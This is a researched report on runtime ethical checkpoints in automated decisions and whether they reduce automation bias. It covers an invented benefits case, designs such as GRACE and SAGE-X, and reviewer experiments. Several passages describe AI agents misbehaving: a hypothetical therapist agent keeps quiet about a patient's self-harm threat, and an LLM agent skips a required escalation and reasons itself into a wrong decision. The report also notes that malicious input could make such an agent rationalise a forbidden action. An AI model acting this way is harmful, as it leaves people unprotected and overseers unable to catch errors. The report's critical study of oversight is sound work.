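# Runtime ethical checkpoints in automated decisions, and whether they reduce automation bias

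## What an ethical checkpoint is and what automation bias is

An ethical checkpoint is a point at which an automated system must hold a decision until a person reassesses it, because the decision has crossed a moral threshold. The system's operators set that threshold in advance, such as a number of expected deaths or an irreversible effect on someone's life. Automation bias is people's tendency to follow an automated cue, or to be reassured by the absence of one, despite contrary evidence that they have or could easily get. A checkpoint relies on a person to catch the machine's mistakes, and automation bias is a well-documented reason why that person may miss them. The hope is that having to stop over a morally serious decision will make people examine it more carefully than they normally would.

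### One decision, four parts

In an invented case, a benefits agency's software compares claims with airline records. It finds that a mother in Belfast flew to Spain in June, finds no flight home, and recommends that the agency stop her child payments from Monday. In fact, she flew back to Dublin and drove across the border. Her payroll record, which the agency can look up, shows wages from a Belfast employer for every week since.

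The agency's checkpoint has four parts. The moral threshold is a rule that no automated decision may take away more than a tenth of the income of a household with children until a person has looked at it again. The trigger is whatever checks whether a case crosses that threshold, here a few lines of code that divide the child payment by the income on file. The trigger can miss a family well over the threshold if, for example, the income on file is three years old. During the hold, the payments continue and the stop order waits in a queue. In the reassessment, a caseworker, called the reviewer, goes through the case afresh. She can confirm the stop, override it (set the recommendation aside), or escalate it (pass the decision to somebody more senior).

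The case is invented, but it closely resembles a real one. In August 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, began checking Child Benefit claims against Home Office travel data on a large scale. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, describes what happened. During a pilot in 2024, HMRC staff had first checked the payroll system for signs that the claimant still worked in the UK, which ruled out 12% of the matches. HMRC removed this step for the full rollout, largely because it had to use temporary staff and judged the check too complicated for them. It then opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended the payments as it opened each one. The auditors estimate that 38% of the cases proved ineligible, while 59% proved eligible or were ruled out once HMRC restored the payroll check. The people affected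 included some who had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home over the land border.

Since March 2026 HMRC has given claimants a month to prove their eligibility before it suspends anything. This hold is only part of a checkpoint, because it applies to every claimant in the exercise, has no moral threshold, and relies on the claimant for new evidence. HMRC also changed the forms, the data and the upfront checks at the same time, so even good results from the second rollout would not show how much the wait contributed.

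### Reviews, audits and blanket approval

No single paper established the term "ethical checkpoint", and writers use it for different things. *Not All That Can Be Automated Should Be Automated* (2026) puts ethical checkpoints at the design, testing, deployment and later evaluation of a system. In the benefits case, that would mean a committee discussing whether to use airline records. Leslie (2019), in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, written for the Alan Turing Institute, sets out a full version of such a review, in which a public-sector team considers whether its project is permissible, fair, worthy of trust and justifiable. The team might well have spotted the land border, but it would be approving or rejecting a whole class of decisions without seeing individual files such as the Belfast family's.

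*Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) comes closer. If a fairness measure for some language group worsens past a set limit, the software blocks the new model, and a reviewer must approve its release after a fresh test. However, the block applies to the release of a model, not to a decision about a person.

An audit takes place after decisions have taken effect. It might find in October that the agency had wrongly stopped thousands of payments. The agency could then repay the money, but people would already have missed their July rent. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that oversight during operation can matter most because a person can still step in before the output takes effect.

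A hold suits only some moral concerns. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, argues that intervention during operation fits best where harm must be prevented before the action, the machine can observe the relevant facts, the rule is clear and mistakes are hard to undo. His example is a purchasing agent, an AI program that drafts orders for a company. A rule that purchases above 5,000 euros need human approval easily meets these conditions, but a rule that suppliers should be ranked fairly does not, and he leaves it mainly to design, audits and human review of exceptions. This is a position paper with a worked example and no test results. Still, it shows that the conditions easiest to code into an ethical checkpoint often have the least ethical content. "More than a tenth of household income", for example, is a stand-in for hardship, and some families will be in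 serious trouble at a twentieth.

A checkpoint also differs from human approval of every decision because it holds only some cases for review. If the caseworker has to sign off every stop order, nothing marks the Belfast case as one that deserves more of her time. Holding only some cases is meant to protect against alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to warnings after seeing many unimportant ones, but this works only if holds are fairly rare. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) treats a frequent need for human intervention as a sign that a system is not fit for use. By that standard, an agency whose threshold holds half its caseload should fix the matching before it hires more reviewers.

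Within these limits, the term still covers a range of designs. Hospital software interrupts a doctor who prescribes a dangerous combination of drugs. Military rules refer a strike to a higher commander when the expected civilian deaths exceed a set number. An AI agent asks its user before it deletes files. The robot in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) has an enforcer program that keeps its behaviour within social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules, so software does the work that the benefits agency gives to a caseworker. No study appears to have tested all four parts of a checkpoint together, so evidence from any one field applies to only some of the parts.

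### Automation bias at the reviewer's desk

Suppose the trigger fires and the Belfast case reaches the reviewer. If she confirms the stop although the payroll record contradicts it, she makes a commission error, which means acting on a wrong automated recommendation. An omission error is a failure to act because the system gave no warning. Suppose instead that the old income figure keeps the trigger from firing, and a caseworker handling the family's file for another reason sees both the stop order and a letter about rent arrears. If she does nothing because she assumes the checkpoint would have held a serious case, she makes an omission error. The lack of a hold misled her, so an agency that installs a checkpoint also gives its staff a new way to make this error.

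*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting automated advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance as rejecting it when it is right. The reviewer over-relies if she stops the Belfast family's money. She under-relies if the family has in fact moved to Spain and she overrides the stop because she distrusts the software. *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) calls this attitude "automation distrust bias", and a checkpoint that makes reviewers afraid to trust the software could easily produce it.

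Over-reliance only requires that a person accepted wrong advice, while automation bias also requires that contradicting evidence was within reach. If the mother had been on unpaid leave, and the agency held nothing that contradicted the airline record, a reviewer who confirmed the stop would have been wrong but not biased. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, count evidence as within reach if someone with the right expertise for the job could recognise it as contradictory with proper effort. A payroll record two clicks away meets this definition, but one that takes three weeks and a signed request to obtain does not, even though the agency has it.

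Some researchers use a narrower test of over-reliance that requires the person's own first answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) adopts a scheme in which a reviewer over-relies if she starts out right, receives wrong advice and changes her mind. If she starts out wrong and keeps her answer despite correct advice, that counts as "incorrect self-reliance". Many offices cannot use this test because the recommendation is already on the screen when the reviewer opens the file, so she never forms a first answer that anyone could record.

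### Not looking, and looking but deferring

When the reviewer wrongly confirms the stop, the agency's log shows one click, but Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias that may have led to it. In weak automation bias, she never opens the payroll record. In strong automation bias, she opens it, sees the Belfast wages, and confirms the stop anyway because she trusts the matching software more than the record or her own judgment. "Weak" describes how little she engaged with the evidence, and the harm is the same in both cases.

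The distinction relates to two explanations in the research. One is that people save mental effort by relying on the cue instead of searching for information themselves, which is how Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues understood their experiments with pilots and students. The other is that people trust the system more than its performance warrants. Saving effort explains why someone doesn't look, while excessive trust can also explain why someone looks and still follows the machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists both among the causes, and each may dominate in different conditions. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Skitka's group found that belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted compliance when the contradicting information was easy to see, but only weakly when people had to find it. If that holds generally, a checkpoint that shows the reviewer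 the payroll record will remove many errors caused by saving effort, and most of the remaining errors will come from excessive trust.

Does strong bias really occur? Jovchevski and colleagues rely partly on an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images with and without AI help. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates the experts adopted an AI figure that contradicted their own judgement. That improved the estimate 29 times. The other 38 times, about 7% of all the assisted estimates, it overturned a judgement that had been correct. (*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), also on pathology, describes the same way of counting automation bias and traces it to a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues.)

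A sceptic can answer that the experiment did not control for confidence. An unsure pathologist who follows a usually reliable tool may be acting sensibly, and will still sometimes be wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues reply with the example of a loan officer who judges an applicant creditworthy with little confidence, then defers to a software score of "high risk". He knows that the software's training data included too few people whose income varies like this applicant's. His low confidence does not excuse him, because he had a specific reason to distrust this score.

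The reply works for the loan officer but doesn't settle the pathology result. Nothing in the account shows that the experts had such a reason in the 38 bad cases, and 38 against 29 makes deferring a poor choice on balance, though not an absurd one. A trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues gives firmer support. Among players who had judged a stranger very likely to refuse to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when advice to cooperate was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect. Since these players acted against a definite view they had already formed, strong bias does seem to be real, although a game between strangers is quite different from work in a benefits office.

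So a pause may get a reviewer to look at the file without making her less deferential to the software. If she confirmed the stop because she was rushing, an hour with the file open may be all she needs. If she believes the matching software is more reliable than payroll records, the hour gives her time to think of reasons why the record must be wrong (perhaps somebody else is using the mother's name at work). Other designs target her judgement more directly. Cognitive forcing requires a person to think about a case before accepting advice on it, for example by writing down her own answer first. Jovchevski and colleagues favour "reflection machines", programs that question the user about the recommendation, though they concede that any compulsory reflection can become routine.

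Some wrong confirmations do not involve automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. They also exclude deference out of self-protection, and cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment software was particularly reliable but preferred to use it because it lowered their own professional risk. A reviewer with sixty held cases to clear before lunch, or one who must justify overrides in writing but not confirmations, may confirm the Belfast stop even though she sees that it is wrong. More reflection will not help her, because she has already recognized the error.

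### Three questions about the same checkpoint

People arguing about checkpoints often conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether a checkpoint catches more wrong decisions, whether it makes the reviewer less biased, and whether it only changes who gets the blame. During the hold, the mother might phone the agency and send in her payslips. If the rules oblige the reviewer to accept them, the agency avoids a wrong decision, but the reviewer remains as deferential as before. HMRC's month of notice could work this way. Conversely, training could make the reviewer read payroll records carefully, while the cases of the families in most danger never reach her because the trigger uses old income figures.

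These questions also need different measurements. To learn whether a checkpoint catches more errors, the agency has to compare how many wrong decisions take effect with and without it, and count the correct decisions that reviewers delay or reverse. To measure automation bias, it can plant wrong recommendations in files that contain the contradicting evidence and see how many the reviewer confirms. The EDPS checklist recommends roughly this kind of test, using simulated anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond. Counting overrides isn't enough to answer either question, since a reviewer who distrusts the software will also override plenty of good advice.

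Blame is harder to measure. Once the reviewer has confirmed the stop, her name is on the decision, and the agency can blame her whether or not she had the time and authority to do anything else. The EDPS warned in 2025 against using a human in the process to deflect accountability, and its 2026 checklist includes analysing root causes after a failure instead of finding a scapegoat. But making a named person responsible does not always deflect accountability. HMRC had no single senior owner for its travel-data exercise, and operational staff dropped the payroll check without formally assessing the risk. An owner who had to answer for that choice might have stopped it. If a checkpoint had recorded only the temporary worker who handled the file, the blame would have fallen on someone far removed from the decision that did the damage.

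## How checkpoints are built: rules, triggers and responses

Engineers first developed ethical checkpoints for weapons. Around 2009, Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed an "ethical governor", a separate program that checks an autonomous weapon's proposed actions before the weapon carries them out. Researchers generally regard it as the first program to reason explicitly about ethics, and *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) begins its survey of such programs with it.

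The governor steps in only when a proposed action is lethal. It turns the system's information about the situation into logical statements, for instance that the target is a tank and that a hospital stands nearby. It then compares these statements with a list of prohibitions and obligations, which represent the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If the strike breaks any prohibition or leaves any obligation unmet, the governor vetoes it. Before a permitted strike goes ahead, the governor searches for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position that gives the best chance of destroying the target with the least collateral damage.

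All of this depends on the logical statements being true. Arkin's group openly made the very large assumption that the weapon could identify its targets accurately "despite the fog of war", and their case studies supplied the relevant facts in advance. Dennis and Fisher found much the same in the other systems they surveyed. The researchers used a very simple method to turn sensor readings into facts, or supplied the facts directly, and concentrated on the reasoning. The equivalent in the benefits agency would be to test the checkpoint only on families whose income figures are up to date.

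Arkin later helped to adapt the design for health care. People with Parkinson's disease often lose control of their facial muscles, so caregivers miss facial cues and the quality of care can suffer. The new governor monitors the patient and the caregiver for signs of trouble, such as raised voices, and responds with a remark or a gesture. It has to initiate these responses itself because there is no proposed action to veto. Dennis and Fisher call this ability proactivity, and most of the systems in their survey lacked it.

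### If, then, unless

SLEEC@run.time, the system behind the robot in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, uses rules that can require an action as well as forbid one. SLEEC stands for "social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural". Each rule starts with a default and adds exceptions:

*If C0 then O0, unless C1, in which case O1, unless C2, in which case O2.*

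Each C is a condition that the robot can check, and each O is an obligation, something the robot must then do. The software works down the rule as follows:

- If C0 is true and C1 is false, the robot does O0.
- If C0 and C1 are true and C2 is false, it does O1.
- If all three are true, it does O2.

A later exception overrides an earlier one, but only if all the earlier conditions also hold. If C0 and C2 are true and C1 is false, the robot does O0, as it would if C2 were false.

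The rules run inside a control loop called MAPE-K, for monitor, analyse, plan and execute, with a shared store of knowledge. The monitor reads the sensors and converts the readings into conditions, so that a room at 26°C or more becomes "too warm". When a condition changes, the enforcer component works out which rules now apply (analyse) and which obligations follow (plan). An executor translates those obligations into tasks, which the robot's own controller carries out instead of what it had planned. The rules are in a separate file from the rest of the robot's software, so the developers can change them while the robot is running.

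In the terms used for the Belfast case, the conditions are the thresholds, and the monitor and enforcer together are the trigger. There is a reviewer only where a rule requires one.

### When the robot calls the nurse

The developers wrote nine rules for a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre follow an exercise programme and a strict diet. Each patient wears a smartwatch that sends heart rate, activity and glucose data to the robot. Three rules cover the start of a training session. For example, the robot closes the door for a patient who cares about privacy, but if the room is too warm, it asks permission to leave the door open. If the patient refuses, the robot alerts a nurse instead of starting the session. Of the other six rules, two cover the exercises, two cover meals, one covers requests for food between meals, and one covers the sharing of medical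 data.

The main training rule shows how the exceptions build up. Say a patient has to do ten leg raises. If he does all ten and stops, the default applies, and the robot shows him the next exercise after a minute's rest. If he stops after six, the robot encourages him to finish. If it has already encouraged him, it asks him through its screen how he is and what he would like, perhaps a longer rest or some water. If the exercises have also given him a physical problem, the robot tells him the session is suspended and alerts a nurse, who decides whether he can go on.

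The words "on top of all this" limit when the nurse clause applies. If the patient stops after six leg raises because his chest hurts, and the robot has not yet encouraged him, the clause doesn't apply and the robot urges him to do the other four. If he finishes all ten and then feels faint, the robot shows him the next exercise a minute later. Someone reading the rule in plain English could easily miss this, because the nurse clause comes last and later exceptions take priority.

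The developers chose this order so that the robot would respond in proportion and tell a patient who has lost motivation from one who is in trouble, without stopping sessions needlessly. They also say that severe physical problems belong in the robot's ordinary programming, outside the ethical rules. That division is reasonable if the ordinary programming does handle those problems, but it means the ethical layer does not cover the most serious thing that can happen in a training session.

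The same structure works better at mealtimes. By default, the robot reminds a patient who isn't ready to eat. If he is asleep, it wakes him gently and calls a nurse if he hasn't woken within five minutes. If he is in REM sleep, it leaves him alone and informs the nurse, and if he is also at risk of dangerously low blood sugar, it raises an alert. An at-risk patient who is awake gets only the reminder, but eating is roughly what he needs to do anyway. So whether the nesting is safe depends on the medical facts behind each rule, which can't be derived from the logic.

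### 750 out of 750

To test the system, the developers generated 750 cases with random values for the conditions and listed the obligations that should follow from the rules in each. The software produced the expected obligations every time. The robot received its instruction an average of 76.1 milliseconds after a change in conditions, and never more than 104 milliseconds after.

The correct answers came from the rules themselves. For example, if one of the 750 cases featured a patient with a physical problem whom the robot had not yet encouraged, the software passed by encouraging him. The perfect score therefore shows that the developers translated their rules into code without mistakes, but not whether the rules are good. The test also did not cover the robot's sensing. The developers simulated the conditions and ran the trial on a small wheeled robot, partly to keep its real sensors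 from interfering. They also tried the training rule on a humanoid robot, but that prototype could not yet handle time limits such as the minute's rest.

Speed doesn't look like a problem, since evaluating the rules takes far less time than a nurse needs to walk down a corridor. In a further 5,500 cases with 110 invented rule sets, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses but generally stayed below 300 milliseconds for sets of up to about 300 clauses. A set about the size of a published 39-rule example took 15 milliseconds.

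The developers interviewed four experts about the rules, all academics in fields related to computer science who had published on SLEEC rules. Their comments improved the set. One comment led to a new rule, under which the robot encourages a patient who complains of being tired unless he has said he prefers to exercise in silence. But the developers didn't interview any nurses or patients, who might have commented on the chest pain.

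### A therapist that keeps quiet

GRACE ("Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt") applies Arkin's idea to modern AI agents. In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) object to building an agent's goals and moral limits into one opaque program, because nobody can inspect or challenge the limits separately. They divide the work among three modules. A moral module lists the kinds of action that are permissible in the situation. The original agent takes that list into account and chooses a specific action. A guard checks the action against the list. If the action doesn't fit, the guard blocks it and may send the agent back to choose again or propose an alternative.

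Their running example is an imaginary AI therapist (they stress that they are not recommending one). It starts with two rules, to protect private information and to follow the patient's explicit wishes, and the second takes priority. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so the moral module lists protecting it as the only permissible kind of action. An effective call for help would reveal where he is, so the agent does nothing, and the guard allows this because it discloses no data.

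A "moral advisor", who might be a human overseer or a committee, objects only afterwards that the agent should have reported the danger. The moral module then adds a rule about foreseeable harm and ranks it above privacy. This is a sensible way to improve the rules for later patients, but it comes too late to help this one. A guard that checks only for forbidden actions will usually miss a harmful failure to act, as in this case.

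In the next scenario, the patient sends the same message but adds a plea not to intervene. The duty to report harm conflicts with the duty to respect his wishes, and no ranking resolves the conflict, so the moral module permits either action. The agent then chooses, and may consider how real the risk is and what would best serve its therapeutic goal. If it decides to call for help, the guard checks that the number is an emergency number.

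This seems backwards. Checking the phone number is useful, but the hard moral question is whether to call at all, and no person sees that question before the agent acts. An ethical checkpoint would treat the unresolved conflict as a trigger and hold the decision for a reviewer, if one could answer quickly enough. GRACE already has most of the parts for this, since it detects the conflict and has an advisor. Jahn and colleagues mention proof-of-concept programs but have not yet evaluated the full design. Their planned evaluation includes studies with human overseers.

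### An agent that must ask

*Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes a neurocognitive governance model, named by analogy with the way people stop and check an impulse against the rules. Before any consequential action, an agent built on a large language model has to state what it intends to do, retrieve the rules that apply, and reason in writing about whether they allow it. It then proceeds, revises the action and repeats the check, or escalates. If it escalates, it suspends the action and sends a person a description of it, the rules involved and its own reasoning.

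Three conditions call for escalation:

- A rule prohibits the action outright, so that no revision could make it acceptable.
- The action is irreversible, even if it seems to comply with every rule.
- The agent is genuinely uncertain whether the action is permissible.

Irreversibility is probably the most useful of these for an ethical checkpoint, because it identifies decisions where a later audit would come too late. Uncertainty covers cases that nobody thought to write a rule for, provided the agent can detect its own uncertainty.

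Bandara and colleagues tested the model on software that manages a supermarket chain's supplies, running each of four scenarios ten times. The agent made the right decision in 38 of the 40 runs, and the check added 0.65 seconds on average. In one scenario, the rules required human approval for anything above $10,000, and the agent correctly escalated a $45,000 order in nine of the ten runs.

The paper describes escalation as 100% precise because all 19 escalations were justified. But 20 runs called for escalation, and precision doesn't count the one that was missed. Missed escalations matter most for a checkpoint because the reviewer can't correct a decision that never reaches her. Ten runs are far too few to estimate how often language models fail in this way, but a line of ordinary code that compares the order value with $10,000 would not have failed, however anyone phrased the request.

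Both errors followed ambiguously worded inputs. The agent found the right rules, noticed the tension between them and the action, and then reasoned its way to the wrong conclusion. The uncertainty condition is meant for ambiguous cases like these, but the agent resolved the ambiguity by itself. Bandara and colleagues suggest a fixed enforcement layer as a backup where an organisation needs certainty, and they acknowledge that a malicious input could lead the agent to rationalise a forbidden action.

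Read literally, the first rule also makes the $10,000 threshold irrelevant, because it requires human confirmation for every irreversible action and names purchase orders as an example. The manager would have to confirm a $40 order as well as a $45,000 one. Confirming every order would tire the manager, which undermines Bandara and colleagues' argument that their system avoids alert fatigue by escalating only when the rules warrant it.

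### Gates that a person can or cannot open

Other proposals place the checkpoint before an AI model is released. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* describes three gates at each stage of a model's life. A metric gate compares measurements with limits. A governance gate checks legal and procedural requirements and, for high-risk uses, requires a person's approval. A third gate enforces limits on carbon and water use. The software returns "pass", "block" or "throttle", and the measurement and threshold it used.

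In one worked example, a customer-service chatbot recommends refunds in 65% of cases for one group and 55% for another. The paper treats the difference of 0.10 as a breach of a limit set at "greater than 0.1", although 0.10 is not greater than 0.1. The slip is trivial, but somebody has to choose between "more than" and "at least". That choice has no moral content, yet when a difference falls exactly on the limit, it determines whether a reviewer ever sees the problem.

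A company can also set a lenient limit from the start. To guard against this, the paper requires a documented justification and an independent review of each threshold, though a company that adopts the framework voluntarily could presumably be lenient in those steps too. The author has run no experiments, but he has published a plan for measuring how often the gates block something safe and how often they let through something unsafe. He fixed the criteria in advance so that nobody can adjust the thresholds to make the results look better.

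*The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Ali, 2026) proposes SAGE-X, a framework that includes an automatic go-or-stop tripwire. If a model breaches a critical safety condition, the tripwire halts its deployment, and engineers have no discretion to bypass it. Good results elsewhere cannot offset the breach, as they could if the company averaged everything into one score. People exercise their judgement earlier, when an independent board approves the values that the model must respect.

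Amin and colleagues think that engineers under commercial pressure will find reasons to ignore any voluntary rule, and that tired reviewers end up approving whatever reaches them. If both are true, it makes sense not to let either group make the decision. But SAGE-X is an untested proposal in a preprint, and if the tripwire fires by mistake, nobody present can correct it. People may also come to treat the lack of an alarm as proof of safety, which is the omission error again, with a larger decision at stake. SAGE-X would stop a person from wrongly approving a model that has triggered the tripwire, but it wouldn't make anyone more alert to dangers the tripwire missed.

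The six designs compare as follows:

| Design | Blocks | Substitutes another action | Asks a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical governor | Vetoes a strike that breaks a constraint | Adjusts weapon and aim to limit collateral damage | The veto does not depend on a person |
| SLEEC@run.time | Sets aside the robot's planned task | Carries out the obligation instead | Alerts a nurse under some rules |
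| GRACE | Rejects an action outside the permitted kinds | May propose an alternative | An advisor corrects the rules afterwards |
| Triple-gate framework | Stops or throttles a release | May suggest a smaller model to save energy | Requires approval for high-risk uses |
| Neurocognitive model | Suspends an action while a person decides | Revises an action to fit the rules | Escalates if prohibited, irreversible or uncertain |
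| SAGE-X | Halts a release | None | Nobody can lift the halt |

Only the last column contains anything like the reassessment that defines an ethical checkpoint. In half of the designs, a person has no say between the trigger and the outcome, so there is no reviewer who could show automation bias. These designs rely completely on the rules, and no reviewer can catch a mistake in the rules before it affects the outcome.

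The response also determines how much damage a bad trigger can do. Asking a person unnecessarily wastes their time. Substituting the wrong action causes a new harm, as when the robot urges a man with chest pain to keep going. Blocking falls somewhere in between. It is fairly safe for a purchase order, which can wait, but not for a call to the emergency services.

### When people disagree about the threshold

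All of these designs need somebody to write down in advance what matters morally. Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) raise a serious objection to this in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*. They argue that moral preferences differ between people, change with the situation and often conflict, and that many have no sharp point at which they count as satisfied. They call this "ethical uncertainty". More information would not always remove it, because people can read even a clearly stated ethical requirement in several legitimate ways. One of the team, Gianluca Filippone, also worked on the rehabilitation robot, so the criticism comes partly from someone who has helped build such a system.

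Their example is an environmental monitoring drone, which has to balance collecting good data against battery use, the privacy of people living nearby and disturbance to wildlife. How much disturbance is acceptable may depend on the season, the place and how the local community feels, and a limit that seems right in October could be indefensible in the nesting season.

Such disagreement arose on a small scale with the rehabilitation robot, which refuses to share a patient's data without consent. One of the four experts thought this rule reflected a legal requirement, while two thought it protected the patient's autonomy. The developers chose the legal interpretation, though the choice hardly mattered because the robot behaves the same either way. But if four specialists in the same method can't agree on what a consent rule is for, a hospital's patients are unlikely to agree on how much pain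 should stop an exercise session.

Autili and colleagues propose addressing the problem through negotiation at runtime. They borrow the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard ethics, the limits that law and safety impose, and soft ethics, the choices that remain open within those limits. For the drone, aviation rules are hard and stay fixed. The balance between privacy, wildlife and data is soft, and the system would negotiate it among the people concerned while it operates. Designers would specify how the system learns people's preferences, detects conflicts and stays within the hard limits, rather than specifying the right answer in advance.

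Nobody has built this yet, and the paper sets out a research agenda. It notes that existing automated negotiation methods deal mostly with prices and resources, where everyone can state what they want on a common scale. Someone will need to negotiate on behalf of the wildlife.

The proposed negotiation also seems better suited to setting a robot's everyday habits than to deciding when it must stop. A patient who prefers to exercise in silence can say so, and the robot can adapt without harm. But if he could also negotiate away the alert to the nurse, the rule would fail when he most needed it. A moral threshold protects people partly because nobody can change it while a decision is waiting, when the pressure to approve the decision is greatest.

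A simpler reply works for some checkpoints. A threshold that only calls in a reviewer has to pick out cases that deserve a second look, not settle the moral question. A crude number may be good enough for this, because the reviewer can take account of everything it leaves out. The benefits agency's limit of a tenth of household income, for example, is a usable reason to open a file. This doesn't remove the objection, because a crude number can still miss people. The objection is much stronger against systems that substitute their own action, since there the rule decides the outcome. The simpler reply also depends on the reviewer really thinking about the case, which none of these engineering projects tested.

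### Tests without a reviewer

The strongest evidence in this field is mathematical. Dennis and Fisher describe ETHAN, a program that chooses plans for unmanned aircraft in emergencies, when every available plan may break some rule. A planner proposes several plans and labels each one with the collisions or breaches of the rules of the air it would involve. ETHAN then ranks the plans by an ethical policy. Its developers used model checking, which systematically checks a program's possible behaviours, to show that ETHAN chooses a plan that violates a principle only if all the other options are worse.

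That is a much better guarantee than 38 correct runs out of 40, but it covers only obedience to the policy and assumes that the planner's labels are correct. The 750 tests of the rehabilitation robot can also show only that the machine follows its rules, not that a reviewer judges any better when it stops for her decision. In the supermarket study a manager approves the $45,000 order, but Bandara and colleagues did not plant a bad order to see whether she would catch it. No nurse took part in the rehabilitation tests. The software only sent alerts, and the robot's score of 750 out of 750 did not depend on how a nurse would respond to them.

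## Experiments on how often people follow wrong automated advice

Psychologists have studied how reviewers respond to automated advice since the early 1990s. They usually give people a fairly reliable automated aid, plant errors in its advice, and count how many people follow the wrong advice. These experiments test only the reviewer, with no moral threshold, trigger or hold, and they show how large a problem a checkpoint would have to solve.

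### The wrong engine

The early work came from aviation, where investigators had partly blamed several accidents on misused checklists. Electronic checklists, which track skipped items, looked like a solution. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, tested pilots in a simulated engine fire. The electronic checklist recommended shutting down an engine that was recovering, while the instruments showed worse damage to the other one. Of the pilots who used it, 75% followed the advice. But 25% of the pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake, so the electronic checklist accounts for only the difference of 50 percentage points.

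In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) looked for both omission and commission errors. They had 80 students fly a basic simulator, half with a computer that monitored the system and recommended decisions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Students with the computer missed events it failed to announce and followed recommendations that their instruments contradicted. Aviation Today (2000) reported that their response rates were far below those of the students who had only the instruments.

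Carelessness alone does not explain the students' omission errors, according to *Automation*, a NASA report on this research, because people who faced the same events without an aid did not show the same pattern. The aid modestly improved performance when it worked properly, so whether it was worth having depended on how often it failed.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss what the automated aid missed and to follow its wrong directions.

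### Fifty mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

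| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | nearly 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These numbers probably overstate automation bias among radiologists, though people often quote them as its size. As Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* notes, the researchers did not measure how the radiologists performed without AI. Some of the 79.7% must come from radiologists who would have been wrong without the correct suggestion. Their unaided accuracy is probably between the two columns, so a wrong suggestion lowers it by less than the full 60 points.

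The inexperienced radiologists gave the system's accuracy a median score of nine out of ten and their own skill a two. Deferring is quite reasonable for someone who believes that. The evidence against the suggestion was on the screen, but these radiologists didn't yet have the expertise to recognise it, and a checkpoint that gave them another ten minutes with the image would not have given them that expertise. They were also more likely than their seniors to follow suggestions that were too high, which tends to mean extra tests for healthy women rather than missed cancers.

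*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an eye-tracking study of cancers that AI missed. Ten readers from the British breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to flag, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Unlike the mammogram ratings, this study has an unaided baseline, so the 32-point drop is better evidence of harm, although ten readers is a very small group. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers also looked less often and more briefly when the prompts missed a cancer.

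This is weak automation bias, and a second look might well correct it. But if the checkpoint's trigger relies on the same software that missed the cancer, the case will not cross any threshold, and the checkpoint will not hold it for a second look.

### Wrong diagnoses from a chatbot

Language models can present a wrong answer in fluent, confident prose, which might make it harder to reject. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

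Three assessors who did not know each doctor's group scored the reasoning. Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those given recommendations with planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the doctors' top-choice diagnoses, the adjusted gap was 18.3 points. A clinically reasonable alternative earned half marks on this measure, according to the trial's registry entry as reproduced on MedPath.

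The averages cover all six cases, so the gap was presumably larger on the three flawed ones, about 28 points if the errors affected nothing else. Only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger. But the comparison group received good advice rather than working alone, so part of the gap could be the benefit of that advice rather than harm from the errors. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped, only that it was not enough.

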